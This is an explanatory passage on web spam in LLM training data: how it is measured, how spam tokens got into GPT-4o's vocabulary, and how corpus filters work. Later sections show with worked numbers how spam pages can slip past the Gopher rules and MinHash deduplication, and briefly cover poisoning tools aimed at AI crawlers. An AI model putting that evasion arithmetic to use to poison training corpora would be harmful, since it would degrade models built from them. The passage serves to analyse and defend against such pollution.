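| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | Spam, keyword stuffing, short advertisements, pages with no apparent purpose |
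| User Review | 1.9% | Reviews on sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor |

Together these formats make up 30% of the tokens. Most of that text is surely not spam, but a doorway page for a plumber could easily pass as a product page, and one of the worthless lists that Bevendorff and colleagues found would count as a listicle.

Spam made to sell links is even harder to see in these figures, because the classifier receives a page's text and address but not its links. For example, a competently written article about garden sheds on a private blog network might be spam only because it contains one paid link. The classifier would probably put it under "Personal Blog", the largest format, with 22.9% of the tokens. It might put a forum thread full of automated posts under "Comment Section", which has 8.3%.

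Counts of spam depend on the categories a study uses. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, analyzed more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots, all those available up to August 2023. It divided the documents into 11 types, with no type for spam. Advertisements belong to "analytical exposition", its name for persuasive writing, but an advertisement written as a blog post counts first as a blog, and a company's description of its own product counts as a website. Websites, news articles and blogs made up more than 65% of all documents, and an unknown share of those is spam.

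Parmar and colleagues also rated documents as high, medium or low quality, using a classifier trained on the judgments of human annotators. The annotators' instructions stressed grammar, coherence and useful content. A keyword-stuffed page would score badly on those criteria, but the article about garden sheds might score well, so the share of low-quality documents does not measure the share of spam.

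Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) classified a much larger corpus, *Essential-Web v1.0*, using WebOrganizer's formats and a second set of labels. They started with 248.4 billion documents from 101 Common Crawl snapshots and kept 23.6 billion, containing 24 trillion tokens. The second set separates promotional pages from online shops, and a document can have two labels when one does not fit. They published the labels with the corpus, so anyone can count the documents under each.

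Removing exact copies eliminated 63% of the documents in their pipeline, partly because Common Crawl visits many of the same pages repeatedly. This greatly changes the total used to calculate the percentage of spam. A spam page that stayed online for years could appear dozens of times in the raw archive but only once in the corpus. A page that changed slightly on every visit, as many template-based spam pages do, would survive this step and might be caught only by the later search for near-copies.

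Hojel and colleagues also tested how well people agree about such labels. Six people labeled 1,150 documents by subject, format, depth of reasoning and educational level. Averaged over the four categories, agreement between pairs of people was only about 0.4 to 0.5 on the kappa scale. Two large language models agreed much more closely, at 0.81. Models can therefore label a corpus consistently, but their labels are not necessarily right where people disagree. It is unclear from the averages how much of the disagreement concerned spam.

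Neither corpus can be used to estimate how common spam is in languages other than English. Hojel and colleagues kept only English documents, discarding about half of those that remained after deduplication. An English figure may not apply to other languages, since Ntoulas and colleagues found differences between languages in 2004. Researchers have since found serious pollution in the Chinese part of mC4, the multilingual version of C4.

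The 2.2% also comes from text collected almost entirely before spammers could have a chatbot write their articles. Wettig and colleagues took that text from a pool of Common Crawl snapshots that ends in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Essential-Web includes snapshots up to September 2024, so counting its labels by year could show whether the share has changed since.

### Machine-written pages

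The amount of machine-written text on the web is a separate question, and the answer also depends on which pages are counted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers all 71 Common Crawl crawls from January 2019 to August 2026, which recorded 194.9 billion successful page downloads. Of these, 112.7 billion (58%) contained at least 500 characters of usable text. The researchers exclude the rest because it makes little sense to ask whether a person or a machine wrote a page with almost no text.

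A percentage from such a study therefore applies only to pages with a reasonable amount of text. If a fifth of those pages were machine-written, they would make up less than 12% of all the pages the crawler downloaded. The researchers also use links between sites to weight pages by prominence. A weighted share better reflects what readers see, while an unweighted share is closer to what a crawler collects. The two could differ widely if most machine-written pages are on obscure sites.

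Researchers must also decide how much machine involvement makes a text machine-written. A person may have a model write an entire article, or write it themselves and ask a model to correct the grammar. Counting both as machine-written gives a much larger share than counting only the first.

None of these shares measures spam. A manufacturer's machine-translated manual may be useful to its customers. A spammer can use the same translation program to publish a worthless listicle in ten languages. Counts of machine-written text also miss the spam articles that link sellers buy from human writers.

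Trends can mislead for the same reason, because a count of AI-written pages cannot distinguish a change in how spam is written from a change in how much there is. If every spammer replaced a synonym-swapping program with a language model, a detector of AI-written text would find a sharp rise, although there would be no more spam than before. If spammers used the savings to publish ten times as many pages, the amount of spam would grow too.

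Older labels do not help much in identifying text written by chatbots. Essential-Web has a "Machine-Generated" label, but its examples are garbled text and "lorem ipsum", the dummy text designers use to fill a layout. A fluent chatbot article would normally get the label for its format, such as news article or product review.

### What the counts support

Measuring how much spam a filter removes requires labeling the same collection before and after filtering. The 13.8% from 2004 and the 2.2% from 2025 therefore do not show that cleaning removes about five-sixths of the spam. One is a share of pages and the other a share of tokens, they come from different crawls made many years apart, and people made the judgments for the first figure while a model made them for the second.

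Spam was a substantial part of the web by 2004, even in a crawl that had already excluded some of it. Ordinary cleaning still leaves recognizable spam in an English corpus, at around 2% of the tokens. If the same share held for Essential-Web, that corpus would contain about 530 billion tokens of spam, more than the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

The total is higher if less recognizable spam is included, but the existing labels can't be used to estimate by how much. The 30% of tokens in commercial formats is a poor estimate of all spam because so much commercial text is legitimate. It isn't an upper limit either, since spam can also look like a personal blog or a forum discussion. A better estimate would need information that text-only corpora discard, such as which sites a page links to and who owns them.

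A developer can still get a useful figure for a particular corpus by fixing a definition of spam and checking a random sample by hand. The main difficulty would be deciding whether listicles count as spam. If the true share is near 2.2%, about 3,300 pages are enough to estimate it to within half a percentage point. One person working at the speed of the ClueWeb09 judges could check that many in roughly nine hours.

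## What tokenizers reveal about spam in closed training data

OpenAI does not publish the text it trains its models on, so outsiders cannot sample pages and count the spam. However, the vocabularies of its tokenizers are public. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built from how often strings of characters appear in text, so a phrase that spammers repeated often enough can end up in it.

### How a phrase becomes a token

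Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method from data compression. The program first cuts the text into chunks, for example at spaces, and breaks each chunk into bytes. It then counts every pair of neighboring units and merges the most frequent pair into a new token, repeating this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

Suppose each letter from A to F stands for a Chinese character. The text contains a gambling slogan, ABCD, five times. It also contains the ordinary word AB three times, the word CD once and the greeting EF four times.

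| Merge | Most frequent pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+B 8, C+D 6, B+C 5, E+F 4 | AB |
| 2 | C+D 6, AB+C 5, E+F 4 | CD |
| 3 | AB+CD 5, E+F 4 | ABCD |
| 4 | E+F 4 | EF |

If the vocabulary has room for only three new tokens, the slogan gets one but the greeting does not. If spammers had posted the slogan twice instead of five times, the three merges would have been AB (5), EF (4) and CD (3), and the slogan would not have received a token.

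Tokens get ID numbers roughly in merge order, so a low number means the string was frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer.

Merges never cross the boundary between two chunks. "Watch free videos online" is four chunks, so it can't become one token, however many pages repeat it. Chinese has no spaces between words, so an entire slogan can be a single chunk and become one token. A vocabulary therefore reveals Chinese spam much better than English spam, and a normal-looking list of English tokens is weak evidence that the English text was clean.

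### The phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, with a new tokenizer of about 200,000 tokens meant to handle languages other than English more efficiently. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation. The others came from gambling and pornography, and the longest was an offer of free Japanese porn videos.

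The longest tokens are the most likely to be spam because advertisers constantly repeat long strings word for word, while ordinary writers rarely do. *为什么 ChatGPT 总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling advertisements in its headings?"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology site ifanr, reports that spam accounts for 68% of the four-character tokens and 98% of those with six characters or more.

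Some of this text probably came from phrases that spammers had placed on sites unrelated to gambling or pornography. MIT Technology Review found that Google had indexed a search-results page on a US National Institutes of Health site that listed a Chinese porn site. The porn site's name also appears in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens.

The investor Deedy Das found no such problem in the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens, and suggested that websites in those languages are mostly news. But Hindi and Bengali also put spaces between words, which would keep slogans out of the vocabulary even if they were common in the text.

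### Labeling the tokens

The most thorough study of these tokens is *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which defines a token as polluted if it encodes "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Six researchers with doctorates in fields including Chinese linguistics, sociology and computer science wrote the definitions, and six undergraduates helped them label the vocabulary. All 12 were native Chinese speakers.

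Many of the tokens look innocent. One means "green grass" but is also the name of well-known pornographic software. When the labelers were unsure, they searched Google for the exact phrase and checked whether at least three of the first five results were pornography or gambling.

They found that 773 of the tokens with three or more characters, or 46.6%, were polluted. Of these, 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content. The other 95 related to online video (47) or unofficial game servers (14), or were phrases the team could only call anomalous (34), such as "leave something for the master".

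In the preprint's abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that over 40% of long Chinese tokens are pornography or gambling, which matches 678 of roughly 1,660. In the conference version's abstract, they report 23%, which matches 912 polluted tokens out of all 3,920 the team labeled, apparently including those with only two characters. Both versions use the same vocabulary, but short tokens are mostly ordinary words and lower the percentage.

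The researchers trained a language model on their own labels to label the tokens in other companies' vocabularies, some of which have tens of thousands of Chinese tokens. The model received each token with its top ten Google results.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3, o4-mini | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% |
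| GLM4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0% |

The gap between GPT-4o and the other models is far too large to be a labeling artifact. The lower rates are weaker evidence of spam. Gemma's only polluted token translates as "of game", and DeepSeek's include "sexual disease", a phrase any medical site might use. Llama's 5.77% is six tokens out of about a hundred.

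Zhang and colleagues suggest that the zero for GPT-4 may indicate a clean training corpus. But the zero may only mean that the older vocabulary, which split most Chinese into single characters, contained few long phrases of any kind. Qwen's developers started from that vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, so their list may reflect what they chose to add more than the web pages their models learned from. Many slogans in a vocabulary are good evidence that the tokenizer's training text contained spam, but their absence can have several causes.

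### Why models fail on these tokens

Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models to explain and repeat polluted and normal Chinese tokens. They used DeepSeek-V3 to grade the explanations, and counted a repetition as correct only if it matched the token exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
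|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4-turbo is a useful control because its older vocabulary splits each slogan into several shorter tokens. It repeated every slogan. Its explanations were 14 percentage points worse for the slogans than for normal phrases, so slang and brand names must account for part of GPT-4o's 44-point gap. They can't account for GPT-4o's trouble repeating the slogans, because repetition requires no understanding.

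The usual explanation is that the tokens are under-trained. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and learns useful values from text that contains the token. If the token hardly ever occurs in the training text, the numbers remain close to meaningless. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents automatic methods for finding such tokens. In the paper, "untrained" refers only to tokens that clearly never occurred in the model's training data. The title alludes to SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that had its own token and made ChatGPT produce unrelated and sometimes unsafe answers.

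Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, provide good evidence that the fault lies in the token rather than the phrase. They studied glitch tokens, a broader class of vocabulary entries that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of. For each one, they looked for a way to split the same text into tokens the model handled well. Across ten open models, this repaired an average of 85% of the glitch tokens without changing the models. One model responded to "fortawesome", the maker of an icon library, as if it were a game about building forts, but gave a relevant answer when the same letters were split into different tokens.

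### From a token's number to its frequency

Because frequent strings get low numbers, Zhang and colleagues tried to work backward from a token's number to its frequency in the text. They built tokenizers from open corpora, where they could count each token, and plotted frequency against token number with both on logarithmic scales. The points formed a band that sloped downward. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

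$$F(t_i) = e^{a}\, i^{\,b}$$

Here *F* is the frequency of token number *i*, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data, with *b* negative. If *b* were −1, token 100,000 would be half as frequent as token 50,000.

The researchers used quantile regression to fit three lines, each with a chosen share of the points below it. The share was half for the middle line, and they suggest about 1% for the lower line and 99.9% for the upper. To test whether the lines carry over from one corpus to another, they mixed Chinese pages containing both normal and polluted tokens into four open corpora. They then checked whether the polluted tokens' true frequencies fell between the outer lines from a different corpus. The frequencies fell in that range at least 96% of the time for three of the corpora, but only 60% to 69% of the time for the fourth, Dolma.

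The researchers drew the outer lines so that nearly all points would fall between them. Those high percentages therefore show that the band is in about the right place, but not how wide it is.

A harder test used the multilingual corpus mC4, whose text anyone can inspect. The researchers built a tokenizer from a random part of it and had their detector pick out the polluted tokens. They then estimated each token's frequency from the middle lines of the other four corpora. Weighting by length, they calculated

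$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{polluted}} F(t_i)\,S(t_i)}{\sum_{\text{all Chinese}} F(t_i)\,S(t_i)}$$

where *S* is the token's size in bytes, at three bytes per Chinese character. The estimate was 3.13%, and the true figure, from counting the tokens in mC4 itself, was 2.14%. The method was therefore too high by almost half, though it got the order of magnitude right. It did worse on how the pollution divided among gambling, pornography and the other categories.

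The 2.14% figure for mC4 includes only the polluted phrases themselves, so it is not directly comparable to the 2.2% of an English corpus that Wettig and colleagues classified as spam, which includes all the text on spam pages. One Chinese news page in mC4 contains the name of a lottery game 67 times, mostly before and after an otherwise normal article. If spam phrases typically make up a small part of the pages they occur on, far more than 2% of the Chinese text in mC4 comes from affected pages.

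### The 0.5% estimate for GPT-4o

The researchers then applied the method to GPT-4o using token 185,946, the name of a Japanese pornographic performer. Three fragments of the name are also tokens and seem to have no other use, so the team had four numbers to match instead of one.

The fitted line implies that the name itself made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. To get from the name to the pages it appears on, the researchers collected such pages from Common Crawl, measured what share of their text the name accounts for, and divided:

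$$\text{share of Chinese text on such pages} = \frac{0.000085\%}{R_p} \approx 0.5\%$$

The estimate depends heavily on *R<sub>p</sub>*, the name's share of the text on those pages. The researchers do not report its value, but an estimate of 0.5% implies a share of about 0.017%. If they measured it by length, as they did the other shares, a five-character name would occur about once in every 29,000 characters, which is plausible for long catalogs of video titles. On a 3,000-character page that mentions the name once, the share is ten times as high, and if such pages were typical, the estimate would be 0.05%. The estimate also counts all the text on every page that contains the name, so it is not the share of text about the performer.

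Zhang and colleagues checked their estimate by mixing pages containing the name into the Pile, an open corpus, at 0.5% and building a tokenizer from the mixture. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and the fragments' numbers were also close. With noticeably more or fewer of these pages, the numbers no longer matched. This test is the best evidence for the estimate because it does not rely on the fitted line, but it assumes that OpenAI's text resembled the mixture. The Pile is mostly English, and a token's number depends on its frequency across all languages, so 0.5% of that mixture may not correspond to 0.5% of OpenAI's Chinese text.

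The mC4 test is only limited evidence that the GPT-4o estimate is accurate. The test added up many tokens, whose individual errors partly cancel, whereas the GPT-4o estimate starts from one token that could be anywhere in the band. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI has not released the data needed to check the estimate.

They also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", which is token 188,633. Tokens with such similar numbers should have nearly the same frequency. Almost all of the difference comes from weighting by length, since the name takes up 15 bytes and the greeting six. By this method, the name occurred about as often as the greeting, which is still strange.

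### Whether the model saw the same text

These calculations concern the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. Developers often build the tokenizer early, from a smaller collection, and continue filtering the model's training data afterward. Sander Land told MIT Technology Review that text common in the tokenizer's data may be missing from the model's. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) likewise attributes the trouble with GPT-4o's gambling and adult tokens to a mismatch between the two datasets.

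If OpenAI removed the spam after building the tokenizer, the slogans would have tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training data. The pretraining corpus would then contain less spam than the vocabulary suggests, perhaps much less, and the failures would be a side effect of filtering that was effective but came too late.

Zhang and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which the spam stayed in the pretraining corpus but was absent from later stages such as instruction tuning. The model would have learned that the slogans occur together without being trained to answer questions about them. As evidence, they note that a model given one polluted token tends to output others, and that the slogans on the mC4 news page appear in clusters.

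The repetition results fit the first explanation better. Models can repeat many rare words that probably never came up in instruction tuning, which covers only a small part of what people write, so a model trained on many pages containing the performer's name should at least be able to copy it. For the same reason, the 0.5% estimate is hard to reconcile with severe under-training if it describes pretraining. But GPT-4o repeated 54% of the polluted tokens correctly, so its training data probably contained many of them. Most likely, filters removed much of the spam but not all of it.

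### Newer vocabularies

Zhang and colleagues noted in August 2025 that OpenAI kept the same vocabulary for GPT-5 and gpt-oss, its open-weight models. Replacing a vocabulary takes a lot of compute because a model's embeddings are tied to it.

In early 2026, users began to see the slogans in the models' own output. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported them in messages and code from the company's programming assistant. Another user in the thread had the same trouble with GPT-5.3-Codex, but only in long sessions. A third saw GPT-5.2 print lottery advertisements when it should have called a tool. Web search was turned off, so the text had not come from a search result. Similar output from GPT-5.4 appears in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*.

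From August, the slogans also appeared in the titles ChatGPT gives to conversations. ifanr suggests that the model writing the titles sometimes fails to stop and continues with whatever token scores highest. In many logs, the gambling phrases are mixed with stray words in Thai, Armenian or Kannada. A model reproducing a memorized spam page would be unlikely to produce that mixture, so the output looks more like a general problem with rare tokens. OpenAI's support staff said on July 25 that they knew of the issue and expected future models to fix it. By September, the slogans had become less common in titles and nearly disappeared from answers.

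Open-weight models can be examined more directly. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analyzed the final layer of several models, which holds a row of numbers for each token, to find groups of tokens that the model treats alike. In Qwen2.5, several groups contained vocabulary that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. These groups were present both before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that they came from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found only 48 polluted tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary. Without seeing the offensive words, readers cannot tell whether they came from spam.

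Glitch tokens remain common in recent models. Tang and colleagues tested all 248,320 tokens in Qwen3.8's vocabulary and found that 11.9% failed at least one of three tests. Most of these tokens may be unrelated to spam, since a fragment of a programming term can fail as easily as a gambling slogan.

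## How filters remove spam and what gets past them

OpenAI has not published the filters it applied to GPT-4o's training data, but developers of open corpora describe theirs in detail. Most of these filters remove pages that are repetitive, garbled, copied or unlike the writing developers want, rather than looking for spam specifically. They catch a lot of spam this way, but they usually miss spam that reads like an ordinary article.

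### Links and the choice of pages to download

Common Crawl avoids some spam before downloading it, because its crawler visits more pages on domains with high harmonic centrality. The score of a domain *x* is

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where *d(y,x)* is the number of clicks it takes to get from domain *y* to domain *x*. Domains with no path to *x* add nothing.

If a spammer registers 1,000 domains and links them all to a casino's site, they add 1,000 to the casino's score, because each is one click away. If the casino instead gets one link from an established site that ten million domains can reach in two clicks, those domains can reach the casino in three, which adds about 3.3 million. A spammer can therefore gain far more from a single link on a well-connected site, perhaps in a comment or on a hacked page, than from a farm of new domains alone.

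According to Baack, spam is also the only problem for which Common Crawl's staff intervene in a crawl by hand. They limit each crawl to a few billion pages partly because adding lower-ranked pages would bring in more junk.

A host's centrality is a weak guide to the quality of its pages. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a Common Crawl Foundation study, Ostendorff (2026) simulated a crawler that could download only a tenth of the available pages. Visiting the most central hosts first collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting hosts at random, depending on which classifier judged the quality. A crawler that knew each host's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many as random visiting. In a related simulation, a crawler came close to that ideal by sampling three pages from each host and downloading more only where the sample was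 good. This works because about half of the variation in quality scores is between hosts, so a few pages from a host help predict the quality of the rest.

Other crawlers try to recognize spam from the address alone. *Pre-Crawl Prioritization and Seed Classification for Large-Scale Web Archiving* (2026) compares a hand-tuned system based on lists of good and bad domains with one trained on 25.5 million earlier addresses. On a new batch of about the same size, the number of spam addresses fell from 2.24 million with the hand-tuned system to 0.53 million with the trained one.

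Search engines can also use links to look for spam directly. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen published in 2004, starts from a small set of sites that people have checked by hand. It follows the same random clicker as PageRank, except that every jump lands on a checked site:

$$TR(p) = \varepsilon\, s(p) + (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{q \to p}\frac{TR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here *s(p)* is zero for an unchecked site, and the checked sites share a total of 1 equally. In the earlier example of a newspaper, a blog and a casino, if the newspaper is the only checked site, the casino, which nobody links to, scores 0 instead of 0.05. It would still score 0 if its owner built a thousand sites to link to it. Once the owner posts a comment on the blog, the casino's score rises to 0.16, compared with 0.21 under PageRank. So TrustRank defeats an isolated link farm but only weakens comment spam.

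Corpus developers could calculate a similar score, since Common Crawl publishes its map of links between hosts. But they filter almost entirely by text, as Ostendorff notes, apart from using site blocklists and collections built from links shared on social media. One reason may be a test in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM) by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). They sorted documents into five groups by PageRank, and no group made better training data than a random sample.

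However, that test measured how well models performed, and it used PageRank, which doesn't rely on a set of checked sites. Links are valuable evidence of spam. In a 2007 study by Castillo, Donato and colleagues, link patterns identified spam better than text alone.

### Blocklists, text extraction and language

Developers next remove pages from sites on a blocklist. FineWeb's blocklist covers adult sites, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper about a corpus built on FineWeb. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer English corpus from the Chinese company Meituan. Meituan's blocklist also covers spam sites, and it removed 5.5% of 41.4 billion distinct documents.

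A blocklist works well against a large spam site that stays at one address, but much less well against spammers who keep changing domains or publish on someone else's reputable site.

Text extraction then removes the menus and advertisements around an article, but it keeps advertising written as an article. It also usually discards the links' URLs, which are the best evidence that someone was selling the links.

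Language identification removes pages that a classifier scores too low for the target language. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English, while CuraWeb requires only 0.5. This step removes most Chinese gambling pages from an English corpus. It doesn't remove spam written in English, and a short foreign slogan on a long English page may not lower the score enough for the page to be removed.

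### Two invented pages under the Gopher rules

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, contains the best-known set of rules for removing bad pages. The paper lists keywords written for search engines among the kinds of text that make most of the web unsuitable for training. Developers still use the rules. The recent pipeline described in *FLUX* (2026) has the same limits on length, symbols and bullet points.

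A doorway page might have ten lines, one for each of ten English towns with five-letter names. The first line is "Cheap designer handbags in Leeds. Buy designer handbags with free delivery and returns." The others replace Leeds with Derby, Truro and so on.

Now imagine a review by someone who earns a commission on blenders and has never used one:

"After weeks of testing, our team found that the Northway 300 is the best blender for most kitchens. It crushes ice quickly, runs quietly and comes with a generous warranty. Shoppers on a budget should look at the smaller Northway 150, which has fewer settings but handles soup and smoothies well. Prices change often, so check the latest deal before you buy."

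The table compares both pages with some of the Gopher limits. Shares of text are shares of characters, leaving out spaces and punctuation.

| Measurement | Gopher limit | Handbag page | Blender review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 to 100,000 | 130 | 62 |
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Words containing a letter | at least 80% | 100% | 97% |
| Words found from a list of eight common ones | at least 2 | 2 | 5 |
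| Repeated lines | at most 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Text in the most frequent two-word phrase | at most 20% | 44% | under 6% |
| Text in repeated ten-word sequences | at most 10% | 84% | 0% |

The eight common words are "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Requiring two of them removes bare lists of keywords, but the handbag page contains "and" and "with", so it passes. It also has no repeated lines, because each line names a different town. The limit on two-word phrases does remove the page, because "designer handbags" has 16 letters and occurs 20 times, which accounts for 320 of the page's 730 letters.

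The same 12 words also recur between each town name and the next. These repetitions total 612 letters, far above the limit for repeated ten-word sequences. Exceeding any one limit is enough for removal, so the filter removes the handbag page.

The blender review passes these rules and the others in the set, which concern hash signs, ellipses, bullet points and further kinds of repetition. None of the rules can detect that the testing never happened.

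The handbag page's owner could also get past the rules by pasting the ten lines under 1,200 words of ordinary prose, so that the repeated sequences make up less than 10% of the text. The page would then be about 1,330 words long, about 60% longer than the typical page on a link seller's network.

FineWeb adds most of the rules from C4, but leaves out the one that keeps only lines ending in a punctuation mark. That rule removes many menus and keyword lists. It wouldn't have removed the handbag page, whose lines all end in a period.

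### Deduplication

The repetition rules apply to one page at a time, so they can't detect that a spammer has published the same article at 500 addresses. Deduplication can detect this, and exact copies are easy to find. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, also checks for repeated addresses and paragraphs. The paragraph search marked 19.1% of the characters in the corpus's web text for removal.

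Near-copies need a measure of similarity. Gopher's developers broke each document into all its sequences of 13 words and compared the two sets, *A* and *B*:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair of web pages directly would take far too long, so developers use MinHash, which estimates the similarity from a short fingerprint of each page. When the estimate for two documents exceeded 0.8, Gopher's developers kept only one of them.

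A spammer doesn't have to change much to stay under 0.8. Suppose two 300-word doorway pages differ only in the name of the town. Each page has 288 sequences of 13 words, and each mention of the town changes 13 of them if the mentions are far enough apart.

| Mentions of the town | Shared sequences | Sequences in either page | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 301 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 262 | 314 | 0.83 |
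| 3 | 249 | 327 | 0.76 |

When only three of their 300 words differ, both pages stay in the corpus. Spinning the text lowers the similarity much further.

CuraWeb's developers found the same weakness on a large scale. Their MinHash search left clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages, each built from one template, such as salary calculators for different states. So they compared the remaining pages by meaning, using embeddings of whole documents.

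Deduplication can mistake pages on a specialized subject for copies because they share so much vocabulary. Among the most similar pairs, 37.5% of the matches were wrong when a single match was enough to delete a page. Requiring evidence from several matches reduced this only to 28%.

Deduplication became standard largely because repeated text makes models memorize more and train more slowly. Lee and colleagues, who found the 61-word wedding passage more than 60,000 times in C4, removed the duplicates and trained new models on the remaining text. These models produced memorized text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

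The improvement did not extend to the most heavily repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same models on passages grouped by how often they occurred in the original C4. Exact deduplication cut the share the model had memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that occurred fewer than 35 times, but made no difference for those that occurred more than about 100 times. The paper suggests that deduplication missed some near-copies. Spam is especially likely to escape deduplication this way, because spammers publish the same template in bulk and vary it on purpose.

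### How a quality classifier scores a page

Developers use quality classifiers to remove pages that satisfy every rule but aren't worth training on. One common type uses fastText, a program fast enough to score billions of pages. DCLM's developers trained theirs to distinguish ordinary web pages from examples of good text, which they took from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

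FastText learns a short list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighboring words. When there are only two classes, this amounts to giving each word or pair a single value, *s*, which is positive if it is typical of the good examples. The classifier averages the values on a page and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar{s}}}, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

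During training, the program adjusts the values to raise the scores of the good examples and lower those of the others. "Because" might end up at +2 and "cheap" at −3. A page with an average of −2 scores 0.12, and one with an average of +0.5 scores 0.62. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, DCLM keeps the top 10% of pages.

The handbag page would probably score poorly because its few words are typical of shops. The blender review has a better chance because it explains something in complete sentences. The classifier's score depends on word order only within pairs of neighboring words, so it can't reflect whether an argument makes sense or a claim is true.

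*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb was filtered for educational value to create FineWeb-Edu. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller classifier to predict those ratings. They kept pages with a predicted score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The classifier is a neural network with 110 million parameters that processes words in context, so it is slower than fastText but captures more of a page's meaning.

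### What the classifiers do to spam

Wettig and colleagues tested both classifiers on the 200-billion-token corpus in which they had classed 2.2% of the tokens as spam. With each classifier, they selected the best-scoring 30 billion tokens and measured the mixture again. The table gives percentages of tokens.

| Format | Before | After DCLM's classifier | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
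| Spam / Ads | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Product Page | 11.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| User Review | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Listicle | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 12.4 | 4.4 |

These percentages understate how much spam disappeared, because the whole corpus also shrank to 15% of its size. Under DCLM's classifier, the share of spam tokens that survived was

$$0.15 \times \frac{1.4}{2.2} \approx 9.5\%$$

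The same calculation gives 3.4% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. A random selection would have kept 15%, so DCLM's classifier is only moderately better than chance at removing spam, and FineWeb-Edu's is much better. This makes sense because a spam page can more easily sound like a helpful Reddit answer than like a textbook. But at shares as low as 0.5%, mistakes by the program that labels the formats could account for much of the remaining spam.

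The results for listicles are worse. Neither classifier changed their share much, although Bevendorff and colleagues had found many worthless product lists among high-ranking reviews. DCLM's classifier also raised the share of comment sections by half, probably because its training examples of good text came partly from a forum. We can't tell from this increase whether the classifier chose threads with more or fewer automated posts.

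Zhang and colleagues found a similar divide between garbled and plausible text in their study of junk aimed at AI crawlers. They reproduced the filters for two public corpora, FineWeb and the training data of StarCoder2, a programming model. The FineWeb filters kept only 3.0% of the machine-generated pages from a crawler trap called Nepenthes. The StarCoder2 filters kept 93.6% of the code from a tool called Poison Fountain, although the researchers found defects in 66.5% of the samples they checked. The code looked normal, and the pipeline did not test whether it worked.

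### Rewriting pages with a language model

Some developers have a language model rewrite pages before training. MegaMath Web Pro, a corpus of mathematical text, contains rewritten versions of pages that a classifier had already scored highly. Rewriting can repair clumsy sentences and remove sales talk. It can also turn the blender review into a better-written account of tests that nobody carried out, since the rewriting model works only from the page.

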